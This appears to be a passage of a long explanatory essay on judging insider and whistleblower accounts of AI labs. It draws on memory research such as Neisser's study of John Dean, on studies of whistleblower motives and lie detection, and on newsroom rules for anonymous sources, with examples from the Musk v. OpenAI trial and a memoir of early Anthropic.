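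Dean did much better on the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, three months before he testified. He had asked to see Nixon alone and spent most of an hour setting out the whole affair, including his warning of a "cancer" close to the presidency. His testimony got the gist of that hour right. But he had prepared the report in advance, delivered it largely as planned and probably gone over it many times since, so he was remembering a rehearsed speech. He still improved on it, telling the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president himself, which he had not said.

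Haldeman joined Nixon and Dean for about the last 45 minutes, which Dean barely mentioned in his testimony about the day. During the meeting Nixon said repeatedly that he could get a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered this but placed it on 13 March, and said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman. The transcript for 13 March contains no such remarks. Dean also placed one of his own jokes on the wrong day.

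Most of these errors flattered Dean. He remembered more praise than he had received and more foresight than he had shown, and he forgot much of what happened once he had to share Nixon's attention. Neisser still judged him right about the cover-up. The tapes showed that Nixon knew of it and wanted it to succeed, and several senior officials Dean had named went to prison. The real conversation of 15 September was as incriminating as Dean's version, so he had little reason to invent a different one. Neisser took this as a sign that Dean was trying to tell the truth.

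Neisser studied one man's memory of two meetings. He guessed that Dean, who was ambitious and knew how much depended on his testimony, reconstructed more than most people would. The case shows how wrong a sincere and detailed account can be, but it doesn't provide an error rate that would apply to a former OpenAI director.

### When one memory stands for many

Neisser thought Dean's memory was "repisodic", a word he coined for a memory that feels like the memory of a single episode but represents what a series of similar episodes had in common. Dean remembered the million-dollar remark because Nixon kept making it. Dean got the day wrong, but he was right that Nixon was willing to pay.

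Testimony about a pattern can therefore be reliable even when testimony about one meeting is not. Suppose a former employee remembers what a manager said on a particular Tuesday to dismiss an objection from the safety team. The manager may well have dismissed such objections repeatedly over several months, but never on that Tuesday or in those words. If a reporter publishes the scene as a dated event, the lab may be able to refute it with a calendar. That would count against the scene but do much less damage to the claim that the manager dismissed objections. Nixon hoped that his transcripts would discredit Dean in this way, but they failed because Dean's mistakes concerned particular conversations.

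However, Neisser's idea gives only limited support to claims about patterns. Dean had met Nixon and Haldeman often, so he could draw a general picture from many more conversations than someone who attended two meetings. He was also right about a standing fact, namely what Nixon knew and wanted. A repisodic memory does not contain a count, so it cannot support a claim that managers "always" overruled the safety team.

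The larger difficulty is that Neisser could call Dean's scenes true to the situation because the tapes gave him independent evidence of what the situation was. Someone with a mistaken view of their boss would presumably describe equally vivid scenes that fit that view, and a listener could not tell from the testimony alone whether the view was right.

### What chief executives remember of their own strategy

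One study suggests that people who make a company's decisions, rather than advise on them as Dean did, may not reliably remember even the outline. In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what the strategies had been at the time of the first survey. Of these later accounts, 58 percent disagreed with the earlier reports, which Golden had validated. The errors appeared to be systematic, and he suggested that the executives had either forgotten or were trying to make their past behaviour look better.

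This result is more worrying than Dean's mistakes about who said what, because it concerns the general direction of a company, and Dean did well at that general level. One possible reason is that "strategy" is partly an interpretation. An executive whose company has since changed course may honestly come to see the old plan as an early version of the new one.

Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined Golden's study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and found the situation "not so dire". They argued that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure is reliable and valid, and should neither reject such reports nor use them indiscriminately. Golden replied in the same journal later that year, in *Further Remarks on Retrospective Accounts in Organizational and Strategic Management Research*.

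Some of the 58 percent may reflect flawed measures rather than failures of memory. If a company is cautious in some markets and adventurous in others, a chief executive who must choose one label for it might choose "cautious" on Monday and "adventurous" a week later without having forgotten anything. A question with that fault would produce disagreement after two years even among people with perfect memories.

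Golden's finding is still good reason to distrust a founder's later summary of what a lab was trying to do, but the reply implies that the remedy is to ask better questions. A witness asked "Was the company careful in 2023?" may apply today's standard to an old decision. "How many weeks of testing did the plan allow?" is a better question because a document could confirm the answer.

### How much of a conversation survives

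Laboratory experiments suggest that people can recall little of a conversation even minutes later. In 1984 the communication researchers Stafford and Daly had 128 people hold seven-minute conversations and, five minutes later, try to recall everything said. On average they reproduced the gist of about 10 percent of the ideas, with individual scores ranging from 0 to 40 percent. In a 1979 experiment, Ross and Sicoly tested people after three or four days and found that they recalled about 6 percent of what they had said and 3 percent of what the other person had said.

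These conversations were between people with little at stake, and a board member would presumably remember more of a meeting about dismissing a chief executive. Even so, the recall figures are low enough that when a witness doesn't mention something, such as someone raising a safety concern, that is very weak evidence that it didn't happen.

What people do recall is more accurate than these figures might suggest, although estimates vary. In a 1996 experiment, J. B. Miller, deWinstanley and Carey found errors in about 7 percent of what participants reported. But in Ross and Sicoly's study, only 56 percent of the statements participants attributed to the other person were correct. Their most common mistakes were attributing to their partner something they had read before the conversation or inferred during it. This is a serious problem for insider accounts, because many consist largely of what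 somebody else said. For example, a former employee who read a critical article about a manager before a meeting could later misattribute its contents to the manager.

A long delay reduces how much people remember more than it reduces the accuracy of what they volunteer, because people tend to leave out what they are unsure of. They lose some of this protection when a questioner insists on an answer, as Baker did with Dean. When Sutskever testified that he could not recall the exact words of D'Angelo's request, he was leaving a gap where a less careful witness might have supplied a quotation. He was on weaker ground when a question led him to name Toner as the most supportive of a merger. (Interviewers can reduce the problem by letting a witness speak freely before asking anything specific.)

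People tend to remember jokes and incongruous comments. Pezdek and Prull reported in 1993 that people also recognised sexually explicit remarks better than ordinary ones, even after five weeks, and that the advantage was greater when the remark was out of place. Toner's remark about the destruction of OpenAI was very incongruous for a director, which may be why Sutskever was sure of its gist.

Notes made at the time avoid most of this forgetting, but they are also incomplete. Lamb and colleagues (2000) compared experienced investigators' supposedly verbatim notes with recordings of their interviews with children in abuse cases. The notes left out 25 percent of the relevant details the children gave and 57 percent of what the investigators themselves had said, but almost nothing in them was invented. If executives take notes in a similar way, their private records of a quarrel are more likely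 to be incomplete than false, and will often leave out what the note-taker said to provoke the other person.

### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to believe, once they know an outcome, that they had expected it. Before Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of possible outcomes. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same people to remember their estimates. Participants generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not, though the second effect was weaker. Few remembered being much surprised by anything.

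Dean's imaginary warning to Nixon follows the same pattern. By June 1973 the cover-up had unravelled, and he remembered warning that it might. At an AI lab, an employee who had mild doubts about a model may recall strong ones if the model later causes harm, and an executive who was nervous about approving its release may recall being confident if it sells well. Someone who opposed Altman's removal from the start and someone who came to regret it could both now say they always knew the staff would revolt. A dated message predicting an outcome is therefore much stronger evidence than a later claim to have foreseen it.

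Like hindsight, telling a story for a purpose can distort memory without any dishonesty. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, gave 75 Stanford students a story about sharing a home with two new roommates. Each roommate did nine sociable things, nine annoying things and nine neutral things. A third of the students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority, another third wrote to the housing office to complain about one, and the rest wrote down what they remembered about one. About 20 minutes later, all of them tried to recall the original story.

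The students slanted their letters as instructed, and later tended to remember more of the details that suited their letter. Their mistakes were biased in the same direction. This is partly because writing about a roommate's bad habits rehearses them. But rehearsal can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Marsh found biased memory in a further experiment in which the letters contained little or no specific information. Taking a side was enough to give people a framework that they later used to reconstruct the story.

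These students had no stake in the roommates, and their bias appeared within an hour. An insider may argue the same case for years to lawyers, friends, reporters and a new employer. Sutskever's memo resembled the complaint to the housing office because he wrote it for directors who had asked for evidence against Altman. Writing it could have shaped what he remembered two years later. Altman had also told his side many times before he testified, which could have shaped his memory just as much. The experiment is a reason to give more weight to the earliest version of an account, especially one that the speaker gave before having a case to make. It gives no reason to think either man insincere, and it does not establish that either account is wrong.

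### Confidence and dramatic events

Insiders often say they will never forget a particular day. Psychologists use the term "flashbulb memory" for a vivid, lasting memory of how a person learned of a dramatic public event. They once thought these memories were unusually accurate.

On 12 September 2001, Talarico and Rubin had 54 students at Duke University write down how they had heard about the attacks the day before (*Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, 2003). The students also described an ordinary event from the previous few days, such as a party or an evening of study. A third of them answered the same questions again after one week, a third after six weeks and a third after 32 weeks.

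The students' memories of 11 September and of an ordinary event became inconsistent at about the same rate, but their belief in the ordinary memory declined over time while their belief in the memory of 11 September stayed high. Students who reported a stronger physical reaction at first, such as a racing heart, were later more convinced that they remembered correctly, but they were no more consistent. The students had also thought and talked about the attacks much more than about the ordinary event (rated 5.2 out of 7 compared with 2.5), but this did not make their memories of the attacks more consistent. Talarico and Rubin (2007), in *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy*, found the same pattern over a full year. Talarico's later overview, *Flashbulb Memory* (2024), describes errors as equally common in flashbulb and ordinary memories.

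A much longer study, *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015), surveyed people across the United States in the days after the September 11 attacks and again about one, three and ten years later. The 202 people who completed all four surveys answered six questions about how they had learned of the attacks, including where they were and who they first spoke to. After 11 months, 63 percent of their answers matched what they had first written. After ten years, about 60 percent did, so nearly all the change came in the first year.

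Nearly all participants could still give an account in the tenth year. Those asked to rate their confidence averaged above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, but their confidence had almost no relation to how consistent their accounts were (a correlation of 0.07). One participant wrote in 2001 that she had been making breakfast in the kitchen. A year later she remembered folding laundry in her dorm room, and in both later surveys she remembered ironing there.

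The first report in such a study may contain mistakes, so the researchers measured consistency rather than accuracy. But when two versions conflict, at least one must be wrong, and the one from the first few days is usually the better guess.

People who had changed their story by the second survey were more likely to repeat the new version than to return to the original, so telling the same story in year three and year ten was no sign that it was right. Toner's testimony in 2026 matched what she had said on a podcast in 2024, which is evidence that she had not changed her story to suit the trial. It is much weaker evidence that she remembered the events accurately. Evidence of accuracy has to come from the screenshots and from other people.

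People corrected their mistakes about public facts of the September 11 attacks. The share who knew where President George W. Bush had been during the attacks fell from 90 percent to 60 percent in the first year, but rose to 85 percent by the third survey. Shortly before that survey, the film *Fahrenheit 9/11* had shown him in a classroom receiving the news. Hirst and colleagues found no similar recovery in people's memories of their own morning, since no film could correct those.

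Years of articles and books and a widely reported trial have similarly reminded OpenAI employees of the events of November 2023. They probably remember the public sequence of events correctly, but the coverage has not corrected their memories of what was said to them privately that weekend. An employee's agreement with a published account may also come from having read it, much as colleagues can absorb each other's versions by talking (memory conformity).

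### A memoir of early Anthropic

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), published in October 2026, recounts a former employee's time at the company between October 2022 and May 2023. Vendrov says he wrote down very little at the time, gives the gist of conversations rather than the exact words, and changed some pronouns and identifying details. He calls the account "the experience of one guy in a junior role" and says he has very little idea of what was or is happening at Anthropic overall.

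Apart from a couple of quotations from the writer's journal, the memoir was written about three and a half to four years after the events. It reads like a diary because it consists of short scenes in the present tense, many with dialogue in quotation marks. Some parts deserve much more trust than others.

| Content | Example | What memory research supports |
|---|---|---|
| Journal quotations | His unease about the character of AI assistants | Strong evidence of what he thought when he wrote them |
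| Daily surroundings | About forty people on two cramped floors | Likely to be right, since he saw them every day |
| Distinctive shared events | An FBI agent speaking to all staff about security | Likely to have happened, though the date and wording are less certain |
| Repeated experiences | Failing to win arguments about the company's approach | Fairly good for the general theme, poor for how often |
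| Private conversations | A co-founder describing his contacts in Washington | Gist at best |
| Turning points | The moment he decided to join | Weak, because he identified it in retrospect |

The journal entries are the most reliable part of Vendrov's account. After a manager told him to work longer hours if he wanted to pursue projects he believed in, he wrote, "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like." The entry shows how he took the conversation, but readers depend on his memory for what the manager said. He also chose which entries to quote, so they cannot establish his usual mood during those months.

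Vendrov's general dissatisfaction is believable for the reason Neisser gave in Dean's case. He describes it in several scenes: doubts in November, a friend at the opera in December telling him he was obviously unhappy, and sleepless nights later on. Any one of these could be misdated or a blend of several occasions without affecting the theme. Hindsight is a bigger risk, because he has since left the company and become a critic of it, and someone in that position may remember early doubts as clearer than they were. If the rest of the journal has dated entries from that November, they would be the obvious thing to check.

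Dean's main weakness was that he remembered himself as wiser and more important than he had been. Vendrov does not appear to share it, since he presents himself as a junior employee who could not win arguments and suppressed his doubts. This makes some kinds of self-serving error less likely, but a story about seeing a problem that brilliant colleagues missed can also flatter the person telling it.

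Wording matters most in Vendrov's account of discussing equity with a recruiter. He recalls the recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, and adding that all the co-founders had done so. He says it felt "a bit ambiguous" whether the job offer depended on his agreeing. A single phrase or tone of voice could have distinguished an invitation from a condition, and after four years he is unlikely to remember either reliably. He reports the ambiguity without resolving it, as a careful witness should. An article claiming that Anthropic required the pledge would go beyond his evidence, and the offer letter would be a much better source on whether it did.

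Vendrov's story about the sushi dinner is easier to check than his private scenes. He says the company brought in a chef one evening, and the next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that the luxury set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. The phrase is odd enough to be memorable, dozens of people could have seen it, and the message may still exist. Vendrov disguised personal details, so a mismatch between his private scenes and a colleague's account could come from the disguise.

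Vendrov says that he favoured emotionally intense moments partly because they are "easier to remember clearly" and partly because sharing them did not go against the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. The studies of 11 September suggest that people do remember such moments clearly, but not always accurately. His choice also makes the memoir less useful as evidence of how Anthropic reached particular decisions, since it has much more about how the place felt. He does say that when he arrived, expecting to help set the strategy for beneficial uses of the technology, the company had mostly settled on commercial ones such as customer support. This claim concerns a standing policy that he worked under for months, and planning documents from late 2022 could confirm or refute it.

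On the same day he published a more argumentative essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), subtitled "an attempt to narrativize". In it he pictures the co-founders meeting in a tent at a desert gathering in 2020 to decide on starting the company. He says he is imagining this scene, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic began. But he also reports first-hand that Anthropic's policy staff explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser while he was there. He could remember an aim like this well if colleagues stated it openly and often. His conclusion that the company was therefore bidding for "imperial power" is an interpretation, and its soundness does not depend on how good his memory is.

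## How should a source's motives be weighed?

Witnesses with good memories can still slant their testimony, and people usually check for this by asking what the witness stands to gain. At Musk's trial, each side accused the other of caring more about money than about serving the public, CTV News reported. The judge remarked in early May that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Nearly every insider who testified had something to gain or lose, so jurors who ignored interested witnesses would have had almost no insider testimony left to consider.

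### The interests of people at AI labs

| Interest | Usual direction | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Equity in the lab | Towards defending it | Former staff often keep their shares, so critics may own some too |
| A job at a rival | Towards criticising the old employer | The person may have moved because of what they now criticise |
| A lawsuit | Towards one side's case | Opposing lawyers look for mistakes |
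| A grievance | Towards blaming whoever caused it | The event in dispute may have caused the grievance |
| A policy cause | Towards evidence that helps the cause | A false claim, once exposed, hurts the cause |
| Loyalty | Towards protecting colleagues or a former boss | After a quarrel, people may be loyal to one faction only |
| Reputation | Towards a version in which the speaker was wise or brave | It affects critics and defenders alike |

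Most insiders have several of these interests at once, and some of them conflict. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the jury that the company was deeply committed to safety, and he praised Altman and Brockman. On cross-examination he acknowledged owning equity that he called substantial, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. His colleagues had also once given him a trophy for standing up to Musk. Money, loyalty and an old quarrel all gave him reason to favour OpenAI, but he was also well placed to see how seriously the company took safety.

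Brockman had far more at stake. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he testified his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about a 2017 entry in his private journal that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth in 2017, but it isn't evidence that he misled the jury nine years later. He disputed Musk's accusation that he had enriched himself at a charity's expense.

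During the trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI firm were all moving towards selling shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). Staff with equity in any of the three therefore had a reason to care how the testimony made their company look.

### Denials come from interested people too

A reader who learns that a critic works for a competitor should also check whether the executive denying the criticism owns shares in the lab. Executives have their own decisions to defend as well. Spokespeople respond to criticism as part of their job, and their denials are usually second-hand because they rely on what colleagues tell them about meetings they did not attend.

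A company's denial is evidence against an accusation if the company would have been unlikely to issue it had the accusation been true. Almost any company would deny that it doesn't care about safety, so a general statement of commitment is very weak evidence. A specific denial is riskier. When OpenAI said in 2026 that its preparedness team still existed, staff lists could have disproved the statement, and dozens of employees would have known if it was false. Silence is hard to interpret, because companies often have legal reasons to say nothing whether or not a claim is true.

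### Why a motive to speak is not evidence of falsehood

In early 2001, Fortune was preparing the first negative article about the energy company Enron. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, called the magazine's managing editor to complain that it was relying on a source who stood to profit if the share price fell. Lay may have been right about the source's motive, but Enron went bankrupt that December. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) recounts the call, citing the New York Times.

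A source's motives matter to the extent that they would have led him to say the same thing had it been false. Suppose the imaginary lab dismissed the employee who says it cut testing from eight weeks to nine days. He resents the chief executive and would enjoy embarrassing her. But he knows that if testing had really lasted eight weeks, the access logs and a dozen colleagues would contradict him. His resentment therefore explains why he called a reporter much better than it explains why he said "nine days". It matters a great deal to his other claim, that she cut testing to beat a rival, because no log could prove him wrong and someone who dislikes her might believe the worst of her whatever her reasons were.

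A source's motives deserve the most attention when the claim is about someone's intentions or a long-run pattern, and less when it is about a dated event that left records.

It also helps to ask whether the source gains as much from a false claim as from a true one. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. An informant who invents a fraud will probably get nothing, so this reward mostly encourages people who have evidence. But a rival's employee who wants to damage a lab's reputation may succeed with a false rumour, at least until somebody disproves it.

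Grievances need particular care because they often come from the same events as the testimony. An employee who is fired for objecting to a decision may have both first-hand knowledge of it and a grudge. In Dyck and colleagues' study, 29 percent of the named employees who exposed fraud were involved in wrongful dismissal suits. The researchers could not tell whether companies had fired these employees for raising the alarm internally or the employees had spoken out in revenge for being fired. In a single case, a dated complaint can sometimes settle this, because a dismissal cannot have prompted an allegation that the employee had already made in writing.

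### What researchers know about whistleblowers' motives

Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find who exposed it first. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, ahead of auditors (10 percent) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator (7 percent). The study gives little support to the idea that outside professionals would have found these problems without employees.

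Money appears to encourage employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where False Claims Act rewards are more often available because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14 percent in all other industries. An earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), reported that such rewards had this effect "without increasing frivolous suits". This is some evidence against assuming that paid informants are dishonest.

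Most whistleblowers could expect much less. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Avoiding legal liability for the fraud seems to have been a motive in 35 percent of cases. Unlike a grudge, this motive can lead whistleblowers to understate their own part in the fraud.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined motives in 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, at least 33 percent a grudge and 27 percent a financial motive. The figures add up to well over 100 percent because many people had more than one motive. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether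 a former employee is principled or bitter, since quite a few are both.

The moral figure is probably the least reliable of the three, because whistleblowers like to describe themselves as principled and sympathetic reporters often agree. Beri and Baker compared several points of view on each case to reduce this bias, and they argue that it does not explain their result. The only person they identified who might have acted for money alone was Harry Markopolos, an outsider who correctly reported Bernard Madoff's investment fund as a fraud.

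Neither study can show how often people with a given motive are wrong. Beri and Baker's sample contains only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Dyck and colleagues removed lawsuits that judges dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million, to exclude frivolous accusations. Nearly all the remaining cases settled without an admission of wrongdoing. An investigator testing whether grudges make people less accurate would also need records of the accusations that collapsed, and such records are rare. Fraud also has a legal definition, whereas many disputes at AI labs are about whether a risky decision was reasonable. A grudge can more easily influence someone's judgment of that than their account of whether a company falsified its books.

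### When a statement costs the speaker something

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it, because people seldom harm themselves by saying something they don't believe. Sutskever's confirmation of his memo counted for more because he still owned part of OpenAI. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shortly before his options vested made it hard to accuse him of acting for money.

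The rule's most important limit is that a sacrifice shows only that the source believes the claim, and someone can give up a fortune over a misunderstanding. The source may also gain something that outsiders overlook. For example, an employee who forfeits shares to join a public campaign might value fellow campaigners' respect much more than the money.

Some admissions are tactical. The imaginary lab's chief executive might concede that she communicated badly in the hope that people will believe her when she denies lying. Sometimes only part of a statement hurts the speaker. Suppose a former manager admits that he approved the shortened tests and adds that the chief executive ordered him to. The admission hurts him, so it is probably sincere, but the claim about her order moves the blame to someone else. A reporter who presents the whole statement as a confession wrongly suggests that this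 claim is as credible as the admission.

### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to a case) supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) names all twelve, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy. They argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would take control of the business away from its nonprofit parent and so betray the mission that had attracted them to the company.

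One of the twelve, Todor Markov, had since become a researcher at Anthropic. In a separate declaration, he wrote that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his involvement in OpenAI's exit agreements, which restricted what departing staff could say about the company. He also called the company's charter "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic talent.

OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same," but did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It added that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose), like xAI and like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), OpenAI and Altman also denied Musk's underlying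 allegations.

The remark about Anthropic was fair, since Markov's employer stood to benefit if OpenAI's restructuring failed. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would "lose a lot of money" if Musk won. His shares therefore gave him a financial reason to stay out of the case. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform into for-profit* reports that the group stated in the filing that they had a "significant interest" in the litigation, because the case concerned a mission and structure they had helped to shape. This is an interest in a cause and perhaps in their own past work. Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

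His shares are good evidence against the claim that he did it for the money, but they add less to his credibility than they might seem to. Readers have only his word for how much he owned. One brief was unlikely to decide the lawsuit, so he was taking a small risk of a large loss. The loss also depended on whether Musk won, which had little to do with whether Altman had lied.

The brief and the declaration contain claims of several kinds, and the signers' motives affect them unequally:

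- **The nonprofit would lose control.** OpenAI had announced the plan itself in December 2024. Anyone could compare the brief with the announcement, so it hardly matters who the signers worked for.
- **Some staff had turned down Google or Anthropic because of the nonprofit structure.** The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* describes this claim. Old offer letters could confirm the offers. The reasons for refusing them come from memory, and by 2025 the signers had a cause that those reasons supported.
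- **Altman lied about the exit agreements.** The Decoder reports that he at first denied knowing of them and that documents with his signature later surfaced. The signature does not depend on Markov's honesty. But executives sign papers they have not read closely, and Markov's view of Altman could well have affected which explanation he chose.
- **The charter had been a façade all along.** This is a claim about the intentions of several people over several years. Markov's job at a rival and his disappointment with OpenAI matter most here, and his inference from one episode to the whole history of the charter is weak even if he is entirely sincere.

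OpenAI's motives for its reply should be weighed too. The company was defending itself against Musk and had countersued him that week. According to The Decoder, its current investors' funding depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. Its statement that the nonprofit was not going anywhere also did not contradict the twelve, who had predicted that the nonprofit would survive as a shareholder without control.

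Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief on 1 May 2025. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), she explained that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. She did not decide whether the assertions were true.

One of the twelve, Rosie Campbell (Rosemary in the filing), did face questions a year later. She testified on 7 May 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for very advanced AI, and that she left because she saw no other role there in which she could do that work. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that, when asked under cross-examination about the enormous computing power that AI development requires, she acknowledged that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her belief in that mission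 may have influenced this opinion. It is much less likely to have led her to invent the team's closure, because everyone on the team knew whether it had closed.

### Seeming sincere

Reporters, jurors and readers often trust a source because the person seems sincere. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would usually have given 50 percent. They accepted 61 percent of true statements and about 53 percent of lies, so a speaker who seemed honest was only slightly more likely to be telling the truth. Detectives and judges have done no better than students in similar tests.

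People expect liars to look tormented, fidget and avoid eye contact. Honest people who badly want to be believed can look that way too, and Bond and DePaulo found that speakers seemed more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be believed. People who saw only silent video were worse at detecting lies than people who read a transcript. A later review, *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020), concluded that researchers had still found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying.

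A reporter from The Mendocino Voice thought former director Tasha McCauley looked nervous and sometimes halting in the video deposition shown to jurors. That is no reason to doubt her testimony that the directors could not trust what Altman told them. Altman's manner on the stand is an equally poor guide to his honesty. Jurors may still take such impressions seriously, and one federal circuit's model instructions, which Bond and DePaulo quote, tell them to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

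Participants in these experiments judged strangers after a brief encounter, and many of the lies were trivial. A reporter who has dealt with a source for years may do better, but probably from knowing which earlier tips proved right rather than from reading the source's face. Even perfect lie detection would not catch honest mistakes, such as people's confident but altered memories of 11 September. An editor whose reporter calls a source "very credible" should therefore ask what the reporter has checked.

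## What is lost, and what is gained, when a source is anonymous?

Some accounts would never reach readers if their sources had to be named, but anonymity takes away much of what readers need to weigh them. Todor Markov disclosed that he worked for Anthropic and had much of his savings in OpenAI shares, so readers could decide how far to trust his charge against Altman. If he had spoken to a reporter in confidence, readers might have learned only that a former employee thought Altman dishonest.

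### What readers cannot check

Readers have to guess at an unnamed source's position, and they may guess too high. In 2018 the New York Times ran an anonymous essay by an official who described resistance to President Trump within his administration. Many people took the writer for a member of the cabinet, according to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, but he turned out to be Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff to the homeland security secretary. "A senior employee" of an AI lab could likewise be someone who attends board meetings or manages eight engineers.

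Motives are just as hard to see. The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* advises readers to consider both why a source wants anonymity and why the source decided to talk. For example, an employee may want anonymity because she fears losing her job, but talk because she hopes to stop a launch or damage a manager she dislikes. If an article mentions only her fear of dismissal, readers don't learn why she talked.

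Readers also can't track an anonymous source's record. If a named executive misleads the press about one launch, people may remember it at the next. An unnamed executive can be wrong repeatedly without the public noticing, and only the reporters involved can decide to stop using them as a source.

One source can also look like several, as happened with Toner's two executives and their screenshots. Similarly, if one employee talks to two newspapers, readers will see two stories that seem to confirm each other.

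### Accounts that nobody would give by name

Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of the Washington Post who helped supervise its Watergate coverage, said in ASU News' *Why do journalists use anonymous sources?* (2017) that journalists can often get important information only by promising confidentiality, because a source could lose their job or face legal trouble. John Dean testified about Watergate under his own name, but the Post's reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein had relied on Mark Felt, the second-in-command at the FBI, whom they did not identify. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, argues that their scoop would never have appeared without a promise of confidentiality.

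People who speak openly about an AI company can lose money or their jobs. AIWI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 percent of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, noted that OpenAI said that year it was removing some of the more onerous terms. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but could not find work afterwards. Only one of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's register still works for the company concerned. The fear of speaking openly is therefore reasonable, although six prominent cases cannot establish how often people suffer for it, and several lab employees did criticise their employers by name in autumn 2026.

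Anonymity doesn't remove the risk to a source. According to one anonymous account in the register, OpenAI's security staff gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, then used it to find out which employees had seen information that was leaked to the news. (AIWI did not ask OpenAI about this.) If a company can search this way, a source is safest repeating what hundreds of colleagues know. At the imaginary lab, perhaps a dozen people knew that testing took nine days. An employee who gives a reporter that figure narrows the search to them. If he says only that testing was "rushed", he is much safer, but readers have almost nothing to check. An anonymous account may therefore be vague because the source is cautious rather than ignorant, but the claim is equally hard to test either way.

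Some anonymous sources run no risk. The Associated Press complains, in its advice on when to use anonymous sources, that paid spokespeople sometimes ask not to be named even when they are giving out official information, because they find being named inconvenient. So a remark from "a person close to the company" could come from the company's own press office.

### What newsrooms require

Major newsrooms rarely deal with fully anonymous sources. Potter's *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink* gives one exception, in which the New York Times received an unmarked package containing parts of Donald Trump's tax returns. Normally the reporter knows who the source is, and at least one editor should too.

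The Associated Press (2024) allows its reporters to use an anonymous source only for information that is vital to the story and unavailable any other way. The source must be reliable, be in a position to have direct knowledge, and provide information rather than opinion or speculation. A manager must learn the source's name and approve the material. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, the source's motive for talking.

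Other organisations have similar rules. Reuters' *Standards & Values* treats confidentiality as a promise by the organisation rather than by the reporter, so a supervisor with good reason can ask who the source is. The New York Times tightened its policy in 2016 to require that an editor know the source's name before publication (Poynter, 2016). A few months earlier, the paper had relied on an anonymous source when it falsely reported that one of the San Bernardino attackers had posted openly about jihad on social media, according to iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'*. An editor who knows the name can catch an invented source or one whose access the reporter has overrated, but a real source with good access can still be wrong.

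The Associated Press routinely requires more than one source when the sourcing is anonymous. Reuters will publish a story based on one anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation. The Washington Post prefers at least two sources who are independent of each other and have first-hand knowledge, according to its rules as reproduced by Accountable Journalism. Independence and first-hand knowledge matter more than the number of sources. Suppose a former colleague confirms to a reporter that the imaginary lab's tests took nine days. If she saw the schedule, the reporter has corroboration, but if she heard it from the employee who first told the reporter, the story still has one source. The reporter can ask each of them how they know, but readers seldom learn the answer.

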